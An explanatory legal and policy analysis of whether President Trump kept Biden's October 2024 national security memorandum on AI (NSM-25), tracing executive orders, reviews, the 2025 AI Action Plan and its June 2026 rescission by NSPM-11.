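# Whether Trump kept Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI

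## What the 2024 memorandum ordered and how such a directive ends

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) in American defense and intelligence agencies, on October 24, 2024. President Donald Trump left it in force when he took office in January 2025, though an order he signed that week opened it to review. On June 5, 2026, he rescinded it and replaced it with his own memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

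For the sixteen months in between, published accounts disagreed about the status of NSM-25. The confusion is understandable, because Trump had revoked the executive order that called for the memorandum on his first day in office. That did not revoke the memorandum itself, but seeing why takes some knowledge of how presidential directives work.

### Where it came from

The revoked order was Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad AI order of October 30, 2023. Section 4.8 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the president's national security adviser and deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to run an interagency process and submit a proposed memorandum. The memorandum had to cover AI in national security systems, the legal term for government information systems that serve intelligence, military or similar functions and follow different rules from civilian systems. It also had to guide agencies in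 adopting AI, with risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and order action against adversaries' use of AI.

Biden signed the resulting memorandum six days before the order's first anniversary. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three objectives. The United States would lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, use powerful AI for national security with safeguards, and work with allies on a stable international framework for governing the technology.

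### What agencies had to do

To meet those objectives, the memorandum gave agencies more than 80 mandatory tasks, according to *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025), a post for the Institute for Law & AI written just before Trump's inauguration.

The memorandum gave several tasks to the AI Safety Institute, an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Biden made the institute the government's main point of contact with private AI developers on safety testing. Within 180 days, it had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (general-purpose systems near the cutting edge) before their public release. The tests would examine whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed the development of biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the making of other models with such abilities. The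 institute also had to give developers written guidance on testing and managing risks, and report to the president at least once a year. A senior Biden official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

The memorandum assigned classified testing to other agencies. It gave the National Security Agency 120 days to develop rapid tests of what AI models could add to offensive cyber threats, and gave the Energy Department the same time to seek to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

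The Energy Department also had to start two pilot projects. The first, due within 180 days, would evaluate how well federated AI and data sources (resources linked across separate sites) perform in training and running models at frontier scale. The second, due within 270 days, would provide expertise and facilities for classified tests of whether AI models add to chemical and biological threats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* (2025) describes the mandate more broadly than the public text does, as pilots with frontier AI by national security agencies in general. The only new pilots in the public text are the Energy Department's two.

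The memorandum gave the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to set up a working group on how their agencies buy AI. The group had until day 210 to recommend rule changes to the council that oversees federal purchasing. Biden wanted faster purchases, objective measures of a system's safety, and a process simple enough for companies without experienced contracting teams. The memorandum itself did not change any purchasing rules.

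Biden also told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal authority to bring foreign AI experts to the United States.

Trump took office on the memorandum's 88th day. By then only the 30-day and 45-day deadlines had passed, and every task with a deadline of 90 days or more fell due under him. CSIS had pointed out before the 2024 election that a new president would be in office for many of the deadlines whoever won. The status of NSM-25 therefore determined whether agencies still had to do this work.

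### The classified annex and the companion framework

NSM-25 had a classified annex, about which Biden's public text gives few details. The annex covered further sensitive issues, including countering adversaries' use of AI, and agencies had to report on its tasks along with the public ones. Outsiders who have written about what became of the memorandum had therefore read only part of it.

The second companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), was public and came out the same day. It applied wherever an agency used AI as a component of a national security system. It covered every kind of AI, not only the frontier models the memorandum concentrates on.

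It listed nine prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They could not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the prohibitions were conditional. For instance, an agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, provided that it had tested the system rigorously and that trained staff responsible for the estimates oversaw the work.

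Another list named high-impact uses, which agencies could pursue with extra safeguards. These included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or law enforcement action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist where that could affect the person's liberty, job or immigration status. Agencies could not let AI make the final determination of anyone's immigration classification, but they could let it significantly influence that determination as a high-impact use. Autonomous weapons were left to an existing Defense Department directive, number 3000.09.

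Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to weigh its benefits against its risks, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators. These duties took effect 180 days after publication, again under Trump. An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of them for up to a year at a time after finding in writing that, for example, compliance would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) that agencies appeared to handle most of the oversight internally.

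The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a body of officials just below cabinet rank, could update parts of the framework without changing NSM-25. According to CSIS, ease of amendment was one reason for keeping the two documents separate. Biden's memorandum did require the framework and any successor to include certain contents, such as guidance on prohibited and high-impact uses. Still, a report that Trump "kept" the memorandum would not by itself establish that every prohibition had survived unchanged.

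### Who was bound, and who could end it

A national security memorandum is an instruction from a president to subordinates. Biden addressed this one to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. It placed no obligations on AI companies, whose part in the testing was voluntary. Under its final section, it created no rights enforceable in court, so a judge was unlikely ever to have to decide whether it was in force.

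The rule on how long such a document lasts comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch. In January 2000 the White House counsel asked the office whether a presidential directive differs in legal effect from an executive order. The Department of Justice's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that it does not, because legal effect depends on the substance of the president's decision rather than the form of the document. It added that a directive issues from the office of the chief executive, so it remains in force under a new president until a president takes some later action, unless its own terms provide otherwise. As precedent, it cited a 1969 memorandum by President Nixon on executive privilege, which government lawyers were still treating as a possible constraint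 in 1977, under President Carter.

Nothing in the public text of NSM-25 provided otherwise. Biden set no expiry date and ordered yearly progress reports for at least five years, although he had less than three months left in office. So the memorandum still bound agencies under Trump, by the 2000 rule, until he acted.

Presidents can revoke, replace or modify their predecessors' memoranda without permission from Congress, as Shaw explained. Trump could issue a new memorandum that rescinded NSM-25 and its framework entirely, or one that repealed certain provisions and kept the rest. He could also do either by executive order, possibly the same order that repealed Executive Order 14110. Shaw expected a policy review led by the National Security Council to accompany any of these actions. Trump could also tell agency heads to stop or change their work on some provisions before he issued any formal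 document. This informal route was more likely if the memorandum was not a priority.

There is some legal support for the view that a president can end a directive informally, without publishing anything. In *Status of Presidential Memorandum on Use of the Polygraph* (2009), the Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel doubted that the memorandum had ever taken effect, but concluded that even if it had, President Johnson's later directions to his subordinates were enough to revoke it.

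This makes the lack of a public announcement hard to interpret. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* explains that the National Archives and the Federal Register keep online tables showing whether a later order has revoked or superseded an executive order. But NSM-25 was not an executive order. National security directives need not appear in the Federal Register, and presidents have classified many of them. EPIC gives an example from Trump's first term. In August 2018, about nineteen months after taking office, he rescinded President Obama's directive on offensive cyber operations and replaced it with a memorandum that has never been published.

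Shaw predicted that Trump would repeal the memorandum selectively. The provisions on bias and discrimination would probably go first, and those on foreign threats and building energy infrastructure would probably survive. The testing provisions might also survive, since they imposed no requirements on companies. But Shaw acknowledged that Trump might find it more convenient to repeal the whole document and put back whatever he wanted.

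### Whether revoking the order revoked the memorandum

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, whose list of revoked Biden actions did not include NSM-25. Anyone who thought the memorandum was no longer in effect either had to assume that it ended when the order that called for it was revoked.

That view has some support. The first sentence of NSM-25 presents the memorandum as fulfilling section 4.8 of the order. Biden adopted the order's definitions wholesale and cited the order throughout. News coverage also grouped the two together. MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, a trade press report on the revocation, lists the memorandum among major initiatives that came from the order. On this view, the memorandum was part of carrying out the order, and it would be odd for it to stay in force after the order was revoked.

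The memorandum's force came from Biden's authority as president, not from Executive Order 14110. Section 4.8 of the order only told officials to draft a proposal and submit it, and Biden could have issued the same instructions to the same agencies if the order had never existed. Officials had carried out section 4.8 by October 2024, and repealing it afterward does not undo what they produced under it. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2000 opinion does not discuss a directive prepared under an order that was later revoked, so applying it here requires an inference, though a small one. A directive remains in effect until a president acts on it, and revoking a different document is not obviously such an act.

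Trump's next AI order fits this reading. In section 5 of Executive Order 14179, signed on January 23 and printed in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under the revoked order. Reviewing directives that had already lapsed would have had little point. Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway, in *AI*, a client briefing from the law firm Skadden, concluded that the January 23 order did not automatically repeal everything already in place. According to the Council on Foreign Relations post, the memorandum would also need re-evaluation under the new order because Biden's order had mandated it.

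Other lawyers were less sure. Hunton Andrews Kurth's article in the National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, described it as unclear how far actions begun under Executive Order 14110 should stop or had already stopped. The doubt was partly about the law and partly about what agencies were doing that week, which no legal rule could settle.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 damaged minor parts of NSM-25. For example, Biden had ordered a new committee on AI talent to send a representative to a task force set up under the executive order, and that task force had now lost its legal basis. The definitions that NSM-25 borrowed from the order were a smaller problem, since anyone could still look them up.

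The Council on Foreign Relations post also played down the repeal of Executive Order 14110, on the grounds that agencies had essentially finished its tasks. But most of NSM-25's deadlines still lay ahead. Three of them, including one for a review of intelligence priorities, fell on January 22, 2025, the day before Trump ordered his advisers to begin their review.

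## The orders of early 2025 and the reviews they began

Between January and April 2025, the Trump administration published three executive orders and a budget office memorandum that bear on the status of NSM-25. None revoked it, but two of the orders opened it to review. The third order and the memorandum show what the administration did to similar policies in the same months.

### The January 20 list and the 45-day review

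Section 2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes 78 of Biden's actions, but NSM-25 is not among them. The only revoked action about AI is Executive Order 14110, listed as item (ggg).

The omission is weak evidence that Trump had decided to keep the memorandum. The list consists of 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, and Trump identified none of them as a national security memorandum. The closest is item (yyy), in which Biden had revoked one of Trump's first-term security directives. In section 3(c), Trump ordered his national security adviser, Michael Waltz, to begin a "complete and thorough review" of every national security memorandum Biden had issued, looking for harm to national security, domestic resilience and American values. Waltz had 45 days, until March 6, 2025, to recommend which ones Trump should rescind.

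This review covered NSM-25 simply because Biden had signed it as president. Trump asked only for recommendations to rescind, not for revisions or a list of memoranda worth keeping. He did not require Waltz to publish the results, and he did not suspend any memorandum in the meantime. For example, the order did not lift the National Security Agency's 120-day deadline for its AI cyber tests, which fell on February 21, in the middle of the review.

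Agencies may have slowed down anyway. The AI policy group ARI wrote that month in its explainer *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* that career staff generally stop new work once a president repeals the order behind it, and resume normal operations only when the new administration reaffirms the program. ARI considered the national security memorandum still "in play" on paper, but added that much of the guidance relied on the AI Safety Institute, whose future was uncertain.

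In section 3(b), Trump also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything the government had done under the 78 revoked actions, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Executive Order 14110 was one of the 78, so on a literal reading this review covered NSM-25 too, although section 3(c) is the more natural place for it because it specifically covers national security memoranda. Section 3(b) ordered this review three days before Executive Order 14179, although Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* credits the later order with starting the review of policies inherited from Biden's AI order.

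### The January 23 order and the AI review

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) did not itself end NSM-25, though a quick reading could suggest it did. According to its first section, the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives" that act as barriers to innovation, but none of the later sections revokes anything. Section 4 commissions the AI Action Plan, and section 5 sets up a review of actions taken "pursuant to" Executive Order 14110.

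Whether NSM-25 was such an action depends on how strictly one reads "pursuant to." On a strict reading, the action must draw its authority from the order, and NSM-25 drew its authority from the presidency. On a looser reading, it is enough that Biden issued the memorandum to fulfill the order. The looser reading is better here because Trump expressly included "directives" in the review and put the national security adviser in charge of it, together with his assistant for science and technology and his special adviser for AI and crypto. Choosing the national security adviser would have been odd if Trump had meant to leave out the government's main policy on AI in national security.

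The three officials had to review the actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that were or might be inconsistent with Trump's new AI policy or an obstacle to it. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. If they could not finish immediately, they had to grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed, where appropriate and lawful.

Anything consistent with the new policy could therefore stay. Trump defined that policy as sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. That would easily cover much of NSM-25, which called for faster permits for AI infrastructure and for protecting American AI companies from foreign spies. The safeguards in the companion framework were at greater risk, since agencies had to complete them before using some kinds of AI.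 Unlike Waltz's 45-day review, this one allowed officials to cut parts of a policy and keep the rest.

The order's remedy was hard to apply to NSM-25, however, because Trump told agency heads to deal with "agency actions," and a president's memorandum is not an agency action. The Secretary of Defense could rewrite department guidance that carried out NSM-25, but the three reviewers would have had to go back to Trump to have NSM-25 itself suspended. The instruction on exemptions was easier to apply. Chief AI officers could already waive the companion framework's safeguards, and Trump had now given them a reason to do so more freely.

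Trump told the officials to start this review "immediately" but set no date for finishing it. The 180-day deadline, July 22, 2025, was for the AI Action Plan, although the Council on Foreign Relations post refers to a 180-day review.

### What happened to Biden's other security memoranda

The clearest public result of the January reviews came on March 14, eight days after Waltz's deadline. In the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), Trump revoked 18 more Biden actions, noting that he had asked his domestic, economic and national security advisers for lists of further actions to rescind. Two of the 18 were national security memoranda: NSM-3, on the foreign policy and national security workforce, and NSM-18, on sales and transfers of conventional arms. The revocations again did not include NSM-25.

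This second omission is more significant than the first because Trump was now revoking national security memoranda by number and should already have had Waltz's recommendations. He did not explain why he left NSM-25 in place, but he also gave no reasons for the individual items he revoked. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Rescinds Biden's Arms Transfers Policy* (2025) reported that the White House offered no explanation for ending NSM-18 and no replacement at the time. On April 9, Trump told the State and Defense departments to resume the arms transfer policy from his first term, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinstitutes 2018 Arms Trade Policy* (2025). The government had gone almost four weeks without formally adopting a replacement, so Trump was evidently willing to rescind a security memorandum before its successor was ready.

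The public orders do not list every memorandum Trump ended. Neither list includes NSM-20, a February 2024 memorandum that required countries receiving American weapons to commit in writing not to use them against civilians or restrict humanitarian aid. Waltz repealed it in an order of February 21, 2025, according to a Washington Post report that Reuters relayed in The Jerusalem Post. The Times of Israel's *Trump rips up Biden memo aimed at Israel on rights abuses* reported that two American officials and another person familiar with the decision confirmed the rescission. Waltz presumably acted on Trump's instructions, since an adviser cannot cancel a president's directive on his own authority.

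The absence of NSM-25 from the two lists does not by itself prove that it was still in force. The main reason for caution is NSM-20, another Biden memorandum. The administration rescinded it without publishing anything, two weeks before the review was due, and then left it off the next public list. News of that rescission came out within days because NSM-20 concerned American weapons for Israel and many people were watching it. An unpublished order ending a memorandum on AI testing and procurement might have taken longer to become known.

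NSM-25 was very likely still in effect when Trump issued NSPM-11 in June 2026. Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "hereby rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Trump would have had little reason to rescind a memorandum he had already ended, and he did not add a qualification such as "to the extent still in effect."

Another Biden memorandum, NSM-8, also lasted that long. It was signed in January 2022 and dealt with the cybersecurity of national security systems. It too survived both public lists, and Trump rescinded it in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). The same sentence rescinds a July 1990 directive on the security of these systems, which had outlasted six changes of president. Trump seems to have left some technical security directives in place until he had replacements for them. If so, NSM-25 could have survived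 through 2025 without a special decision to keep it.

### The new guidance for civilian agencies

The Trump administration ended Biden's guidance on AI in the rest of the government much more clearly. In Executive Order 14179, Trump gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget 60 days, until March 24, to revise as necessary the office's memoranda M-24-10, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, on how they buy it. On April 3 the director, Russell Vought (2025), rescinded M-24-10 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21. He replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22 the same month.

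Neither document applies to AI that forms part of a national security system. Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025) notes that Biden's versions had the same exclusion. M-25-21 therefore did not replace NSM-25 or the companion framework, though its wording could suggest that it did. Vought dropped the categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI and instead required safeguards for "high-impact AI". The companion framework had used almost the same term for certain uses of AI in national security systems, which M-25-21 does not cover.

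Vought's explanation of the exclusion omits a reference to the national security memorandum that his predecessor had included. In March 2024 Shalanda Young (2024) added a footnote to *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* explaining that other policies govern national security systems. Her first example was the memorandum, not yet issued, that section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 called for. Her other examples were the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and the directive on autonomous weapons. Vought kept the footnote and those three examples in nearly the same words.

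The omission is weak evidence that the administration no longer regarded NSM-25 as policy. Vought had to change Young's sentence because it cited an order that Trump had since revoked, and he may not have wanted to send agencies to a document that was under review. He introduced the remaining policies with "such as," so the list was not meant to be complete. A budget director also cannot rescind a president's memorandum by leaving it out of a footnote. At most, the edit suggests that in April 2025 the budget office did not want to draw attention to NSM-25.

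NSM-25's absence from a later government list does not show that it was no longer in force. In September 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents that set AI requirements for agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes M-25-21 among these fourteen, but not NSM-25. The review covered requirements that were government-wide or had government-wide implications, and a memorandum about national security systems could fall outside that scope.

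### The missing findings

The White House does not appear to have published a finding on NSM-25 from either review. When Trump signed the January 23 order, FedScoop asked the White House for its position on the memorandum but got no response (*Trump orders review of Biden admin's AI work*). Trump's orders created no rights enforceable in court, so outsiders could not use them to force an answer.

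The administration eventually published an opinion of the memorandum in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on NSPM-11 that calls NSM-25 "outdated" and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates." A hostile review might have concluded something similar in 2025. But NSPM-11 mentions neither review, and by June 2026 the administration had a replacement to promote, so the fact sheet is poor evidence of what Waltz or the AI advisers thought a year earlier.

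The official texts show that NSM-25 was under review from January 20, 2025, and that no published order ended or amended it that spring. They do not show why it survived. Waltz may have found nothing harmful in it, or he may have recommended rescinding it and Trump may have preferred to wait for a replacement memorandum. It is also possible that the review was never carried out.

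## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and the differing accounts

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, 2025, does not mention NSM-25. The three officials who signed it held the posts that Trump had assigned in January to review Biden's AI policies. They were Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, who had succeeded Waltz as national security adviser. The Plan was an obvious place to announce any conclusion they had reached about the memorandum.

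No account published before June 5, 2026 appears to have called NSM-25 rescinded outright. The accounts differed mainly in emphasis. Some stressed that the memorandum was still in effect, and others that it was under review or that officials were drafting a replacement. The errors are in looser descriptions of Trump's AI policy as a whole.

### What the Plan rescinded

The Plan did not rescind anything. In the introduction, the three advisers wrote that Trump "rescinded the Biden Administration's dangerous actions on day one." The plural "actions" could suggest that NSM-25 was among them. But the only Biden AI policy they named as rescinded was Executive Order 14110, and Trump's January 20 list contained no other action on AI.

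One recommendation could have affected NSM-25 indirectly. The AI Action Plan asked the Office of Management and Budget to work with all agencies to "identify, revise, or repeal" rules, memoranda and guidance documents that unnecessarily hinder AI. This covered the guidance that agencies wrote under NSM-25, though it could not end the memorandum itself. Biden had given department heads until April 22, 2025 to issue guidance on managing the risks of AI in national security systems. A department that found this work burdensome now had another reason to weaken the guidance or not issue it.

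The Plan was also not an order. It presents "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver." AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a Georgetown database of AI policy documents, marks the Plan as "enacted," which makes it sound more like a law than it is. Trump supplied an opening quotation, and his advisers signed the introduction. He could still have told agencies to treat the recommendations as instructions, since a president can change a directive informally. But that would have changed NSM-25 only where the two documents conflict.

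### Where the Plan overlaps with NSM-25

The Plan overlaps most with Biden's memorandum on the testing of frontier models, where it has a very similar arrangement under a new name. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

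CAISI is the renamed AI Safety Institute. The AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an online guide, dates the change to June 2025. The renaming did not cancel the office's duties under NSM-25, because Biden had assigned them to the Commerce Department "acting through" the institute, and the department still had the office. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the "rebranded CAISI" had a new head, Chris Fall, and quoted a Commerce spokesperson who described the job as including the evaluation of frontier models. This shows that the office kept its testing role, but not that it was still working under NSM-25, since it could have done the same tests under the Plan.

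The Plan is much less specific than the memorandum. Its testing recommendations include no deadline, no minimum number of models and no yearly report to the president, all of which Biden had required. Biden had also wanted the unclassified tests to cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression where appropriate. The Plan omits these subjects and has CAISI study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and look for backdoors in foreign systems.

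Both documents promote the adoption of AI in defense, but they assign mostly different work. Biden's NSM-25 required defense and intelligence agencies to revise their hiring policies, identify training for their staff within 120 days, and speed up the approval of AI for national security systems. The Plan also calls for AI training at the Defense Department, but most of its other defense proposals are new. They include a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, a list of workflows to automate first, and agreements that would give the military priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency.

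The Plan supports safeguards for military AI. It recommends that the Defense Department "continue to refine" its own Responsible AI frameworks and toolkits, but does not mention the companion framework that Biden issued with NSM-25. Vought had done much the same in his April footnote.

The passages on data centers are compatible. Biden told the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated computing facilities, and to build ones capable of handling frontier AI where appropriate. The Plan recommends new technical standards for data centers that can withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, and wider use of classified computing. An agency could build a facility because of NSM-25 and secure it to the standards the Plan recommends.

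The memorandum and the Plan conflict more sharply on other subjects. Biden had ordered a State Department strategy to promote AI norms that were as consistent as possible with, among other documents, a 2023 code of conduct from the G7 group of advanced economies. Trump's advisers named the G7 among the bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks, and complained that too many such efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct." Biden had also wanted to speed up permits for AI infrastructure in a way consistent with American climate goals, while the advisers promised to keep rejecting "radical climate dogma." Biden had made it a national security priority to bring foreign AI experts to the United States, which the Plan does not propose.

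The Plan did not revise NSM-25, because it did not change any of Biden's orders. Where the two documents conflict, the Plan is good evidence that the administration disliked parts of the memorandum, and an official deciding which of Biden's tasks to take seriously would probably have read it that way. But the administration knew how to amend a Biden directive formally. On June 6, 2025, less than seven weeks before the Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14306, whose title states that it amends Executive Order 14144, Biden's order on cybersecurity. The Plan cites Trump's amending order but neither cites nor proposes anything similar for NSM-25.

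### The accounts from January 2025 to May 2026

Before Trump took office, outside lawyers did not know what he would do with NSM-25. The law firm Covington (2024) wrote after the election that it remained to be seen whether it would be "rescinded, replaced, or maintained." Shaw's post for the Institute for Law & AI called the memorandum's remaining significance unclear, but added that national security policy has traditionally had a good deal of continuity between administrations.

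On January 22, 2025, two days after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the law firm Wiley pointed out that he had not rolled back all of Biden's AI work. Its client alert, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), gives two executive orders from January 2025, one on AI infrastructure and one on cybersecurity, as examples of policies that remained intact. It does not mention NSM-25, but since the two orders were only examples, the omission is not evidence that Wiley thought the memorandum had ended.

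In a January 24 post, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the administration to re-evaluate NSM-25, which implied that the memorandum still existed. The Council also described three possible outcomes for Biden's AI policies. Trump might keep the ones that supported American leadership and remove the burdensome parts, repeal them all and start over, or repeal them without a replacement. Under the first, he might keep NSM-25 "in large part" and cut its regulatory or reporting requirements. Quoted alone, that phrase could suggest that the Council had reported a decision to keep the memorandum, but it was describing one scenario. As far as the public record shows, Trump did none of the three to NSM-25 during 2025.

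The firmest statement that NSM-25 was in force came on April 2, 2025, in a post by another law firm, WilmerHale. *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* states that Trump "has not yet rescinded" the memorandum and treats it as the most obvious of several significant directives that "remain in effect." This agrees with the published orders, including the second list of revocations from less than three weeks earlier. However, WilmerHale cited no confirmation from the White House, so its conclusion seems to rest on the lack of a known rescission. The case of NSM-20 shows that such evidence is fallible. Still, the June 2026 rescission makes it very likely that WilmerHale was right.

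Just Security's podcast episode *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, from the same month, includes both emphases. The host, Brianna Rosen, said that NSM-25 was "still in place for now." Her guest, Joshua Geltzer, legal adviser to the National Security Council under Biden, said that Trump's review presumably covered it and that people would have to wait and see. Both statements were correct. The two statements are not entirely independent of the earlier post, because Geltzer was by then a partner at WilmerHale.

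Rosen also got the date of the executive order wrong, saying that Trump had rescinded Biden's "October 2024 executive order on AI." Biden signed that order in October 2023 and NSM-25 in October 2024. A listener who went by the date could conclude that Trump had rescinded the memorandum, although Rosen said the opposite a moment later.

A year later, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had turned attention to what would replace Biden's memorandum. Anthropic, until recently the only AI company with approval for classified work, refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology. On April 30, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were drafting a broad memorandum on AI in national security agencies. Bloomberg Law ran the story as *White House AI Memo Hits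 Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026), and ThePrint ran a longer version as *White House AI memo hits issues driving Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026).

According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the draft had been "in the works for months" and was meant to replace Biden's memorandum. It urged agencies to use several AI suppliers and required contractors not to interfere with the military chain of command. It also required contracts to assure suppliers that agencies would not use their technology for unauthorized surveillance. The text could still change, and a White House spokesperson declined to comment.

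If the sources were right, the AI Action Plan had not replaced NSM-25, because officials were still working on a replacement nine months after the Plan came out. The report is weaker evidence that NSM-25 was in force, since officials could draft a replacement for a policy that had already lapsed. The report also doesn't establish when the administration decided to replace the memorandum. "Months" could mean that drafting began in 2025, or only as the dispute with Anthropic escalated, although the sources insisted that the draft was not specific to Anthropic. The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026) repeated the phrase after the signing, but it relied at least partly on Bloomberg's reporting, so it adds little confirmation.

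All of these accounts can be true together. A directive stays in effect while officials review it, and also while they draft its successor.

### Whether agencies still applied it

It is much harder to tell whether agencies were following NSM-25. None appears to have said publicly after January 2025 that it still applied the memorandum, but this does not show that they had stopped. Biden did not require agencies to publish their yearly progress reports on NSM-25. The first reports were due on July 21, 2025, two days before the Action Plan came out. If agencies submitted them, the White House had a detailed account of the memorandum's progress at the time. If not, they were probably already treating at least the reporting requirements as optional.

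Some of what the Pentagon did in 2025 matched Biden's instructions. WilmerHale noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called during his confirmation for faster AI purchases, and that in March he told senior officials to reorganize acquisition around software rather than hardware. In July the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). But Hegseth had his own reasons to want AI quickly, and he would probably have done these things without NSM-25.

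Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure also survived Trump's first revocations. WilmerHale found that agencies seemed to be behind schedule in carrying it out. The Defense and Energy departments were supposed to identify federal sites for AI data centers by February 28, but neither had publicly listed any by early April. The Energy Department then published 16 possible sites, but Geltzer observed that it had dropped Biden's emphasis on clean energy. Just Security's notes to the podcast attribute the department's request to Trump's order of January 23, not to Biden's. Although no public document confirms it, agencies may have treated NSM-25 similarly, carrying out the parts the new administration liked, but late and under a different authority.

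The Congressional Research Service paper, updated in April 2026, is slight evidence that NSM-25 was not prominent by then. It explains the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons for members of Congress and does not mention the memorandum. It had good reason to leave the memorandum out, because the companion framework left autonomous weapons to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the paper describes at length. The framework was more relevant to Anthropic's other objection, on domestic surveillance, which was not the paper's main subject.

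After Trump replaced NSM-25, The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* described the memorandum as having "governed AI in national security since 2024." It was probably the directive formally in force, but there is little public evidence that it governed what agencies did throughout that time.

### Loose wording

Three other descriptions of Trump's AI policy could mislead readers about NSM-25, though none mentions it. The first is Crouse (2025), *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump's AI Action Initiatives*, published on the technology site TechRepublic the day after the Action Plan. Crouse called the Plan a "lengthy document rescinding" Biden's 2023 executive order, but Trump had rescinded that order six months earlier, and the Plan only refers back to this. Crouse also wrote that the Plan was not binding, in which case it could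 not have rescinded anything. Readers who saw only the headline might assume that "Biden AI Plan" included NSM-25 and that the memorandum ended in July 2025.

The second came from the administration itself. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet of June 2, 2026, says that Trump eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" immediately upon returning to office. Three days later, another White House fact sheet announced that he was rescinding NSM-25, which it said had burdened the adoption of AI and left American troops exposed. If the memorandum did that harm, Trump had not eliminated Biden's harmful policies immediately. The June 2 claim is best read as a slogan about Executive Order 14110. The next line of that fact sheet says the Action Plan called for removing onerous regulations, so some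 were evidently still in place in July 2025.

The third account came after NSM-25 had ended. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for Arms Control Today, Klare (2026) wrote that Executive Order 14179 directed senior officials to "terminate all measures" Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI models. Trump had instead ordered a review, which allowed officials to keep anything consistent with his new policy. A reader of Klare's article could reasonably think that officials had orders in January 2025 to end NSM-25. Even so, the memorandum would fit Klare's description of those measures poorly, because it did not regulate AI companies.

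## The June 2026 memorandum that replaced it

Trump ended NSM-25 on June 5, 2026 with one sentence in NSPM-11. Section 3(f) of the White House text "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance." The rescission took effect immediately, but Trump gave officials 90 or 120 days to write many of the new rules.

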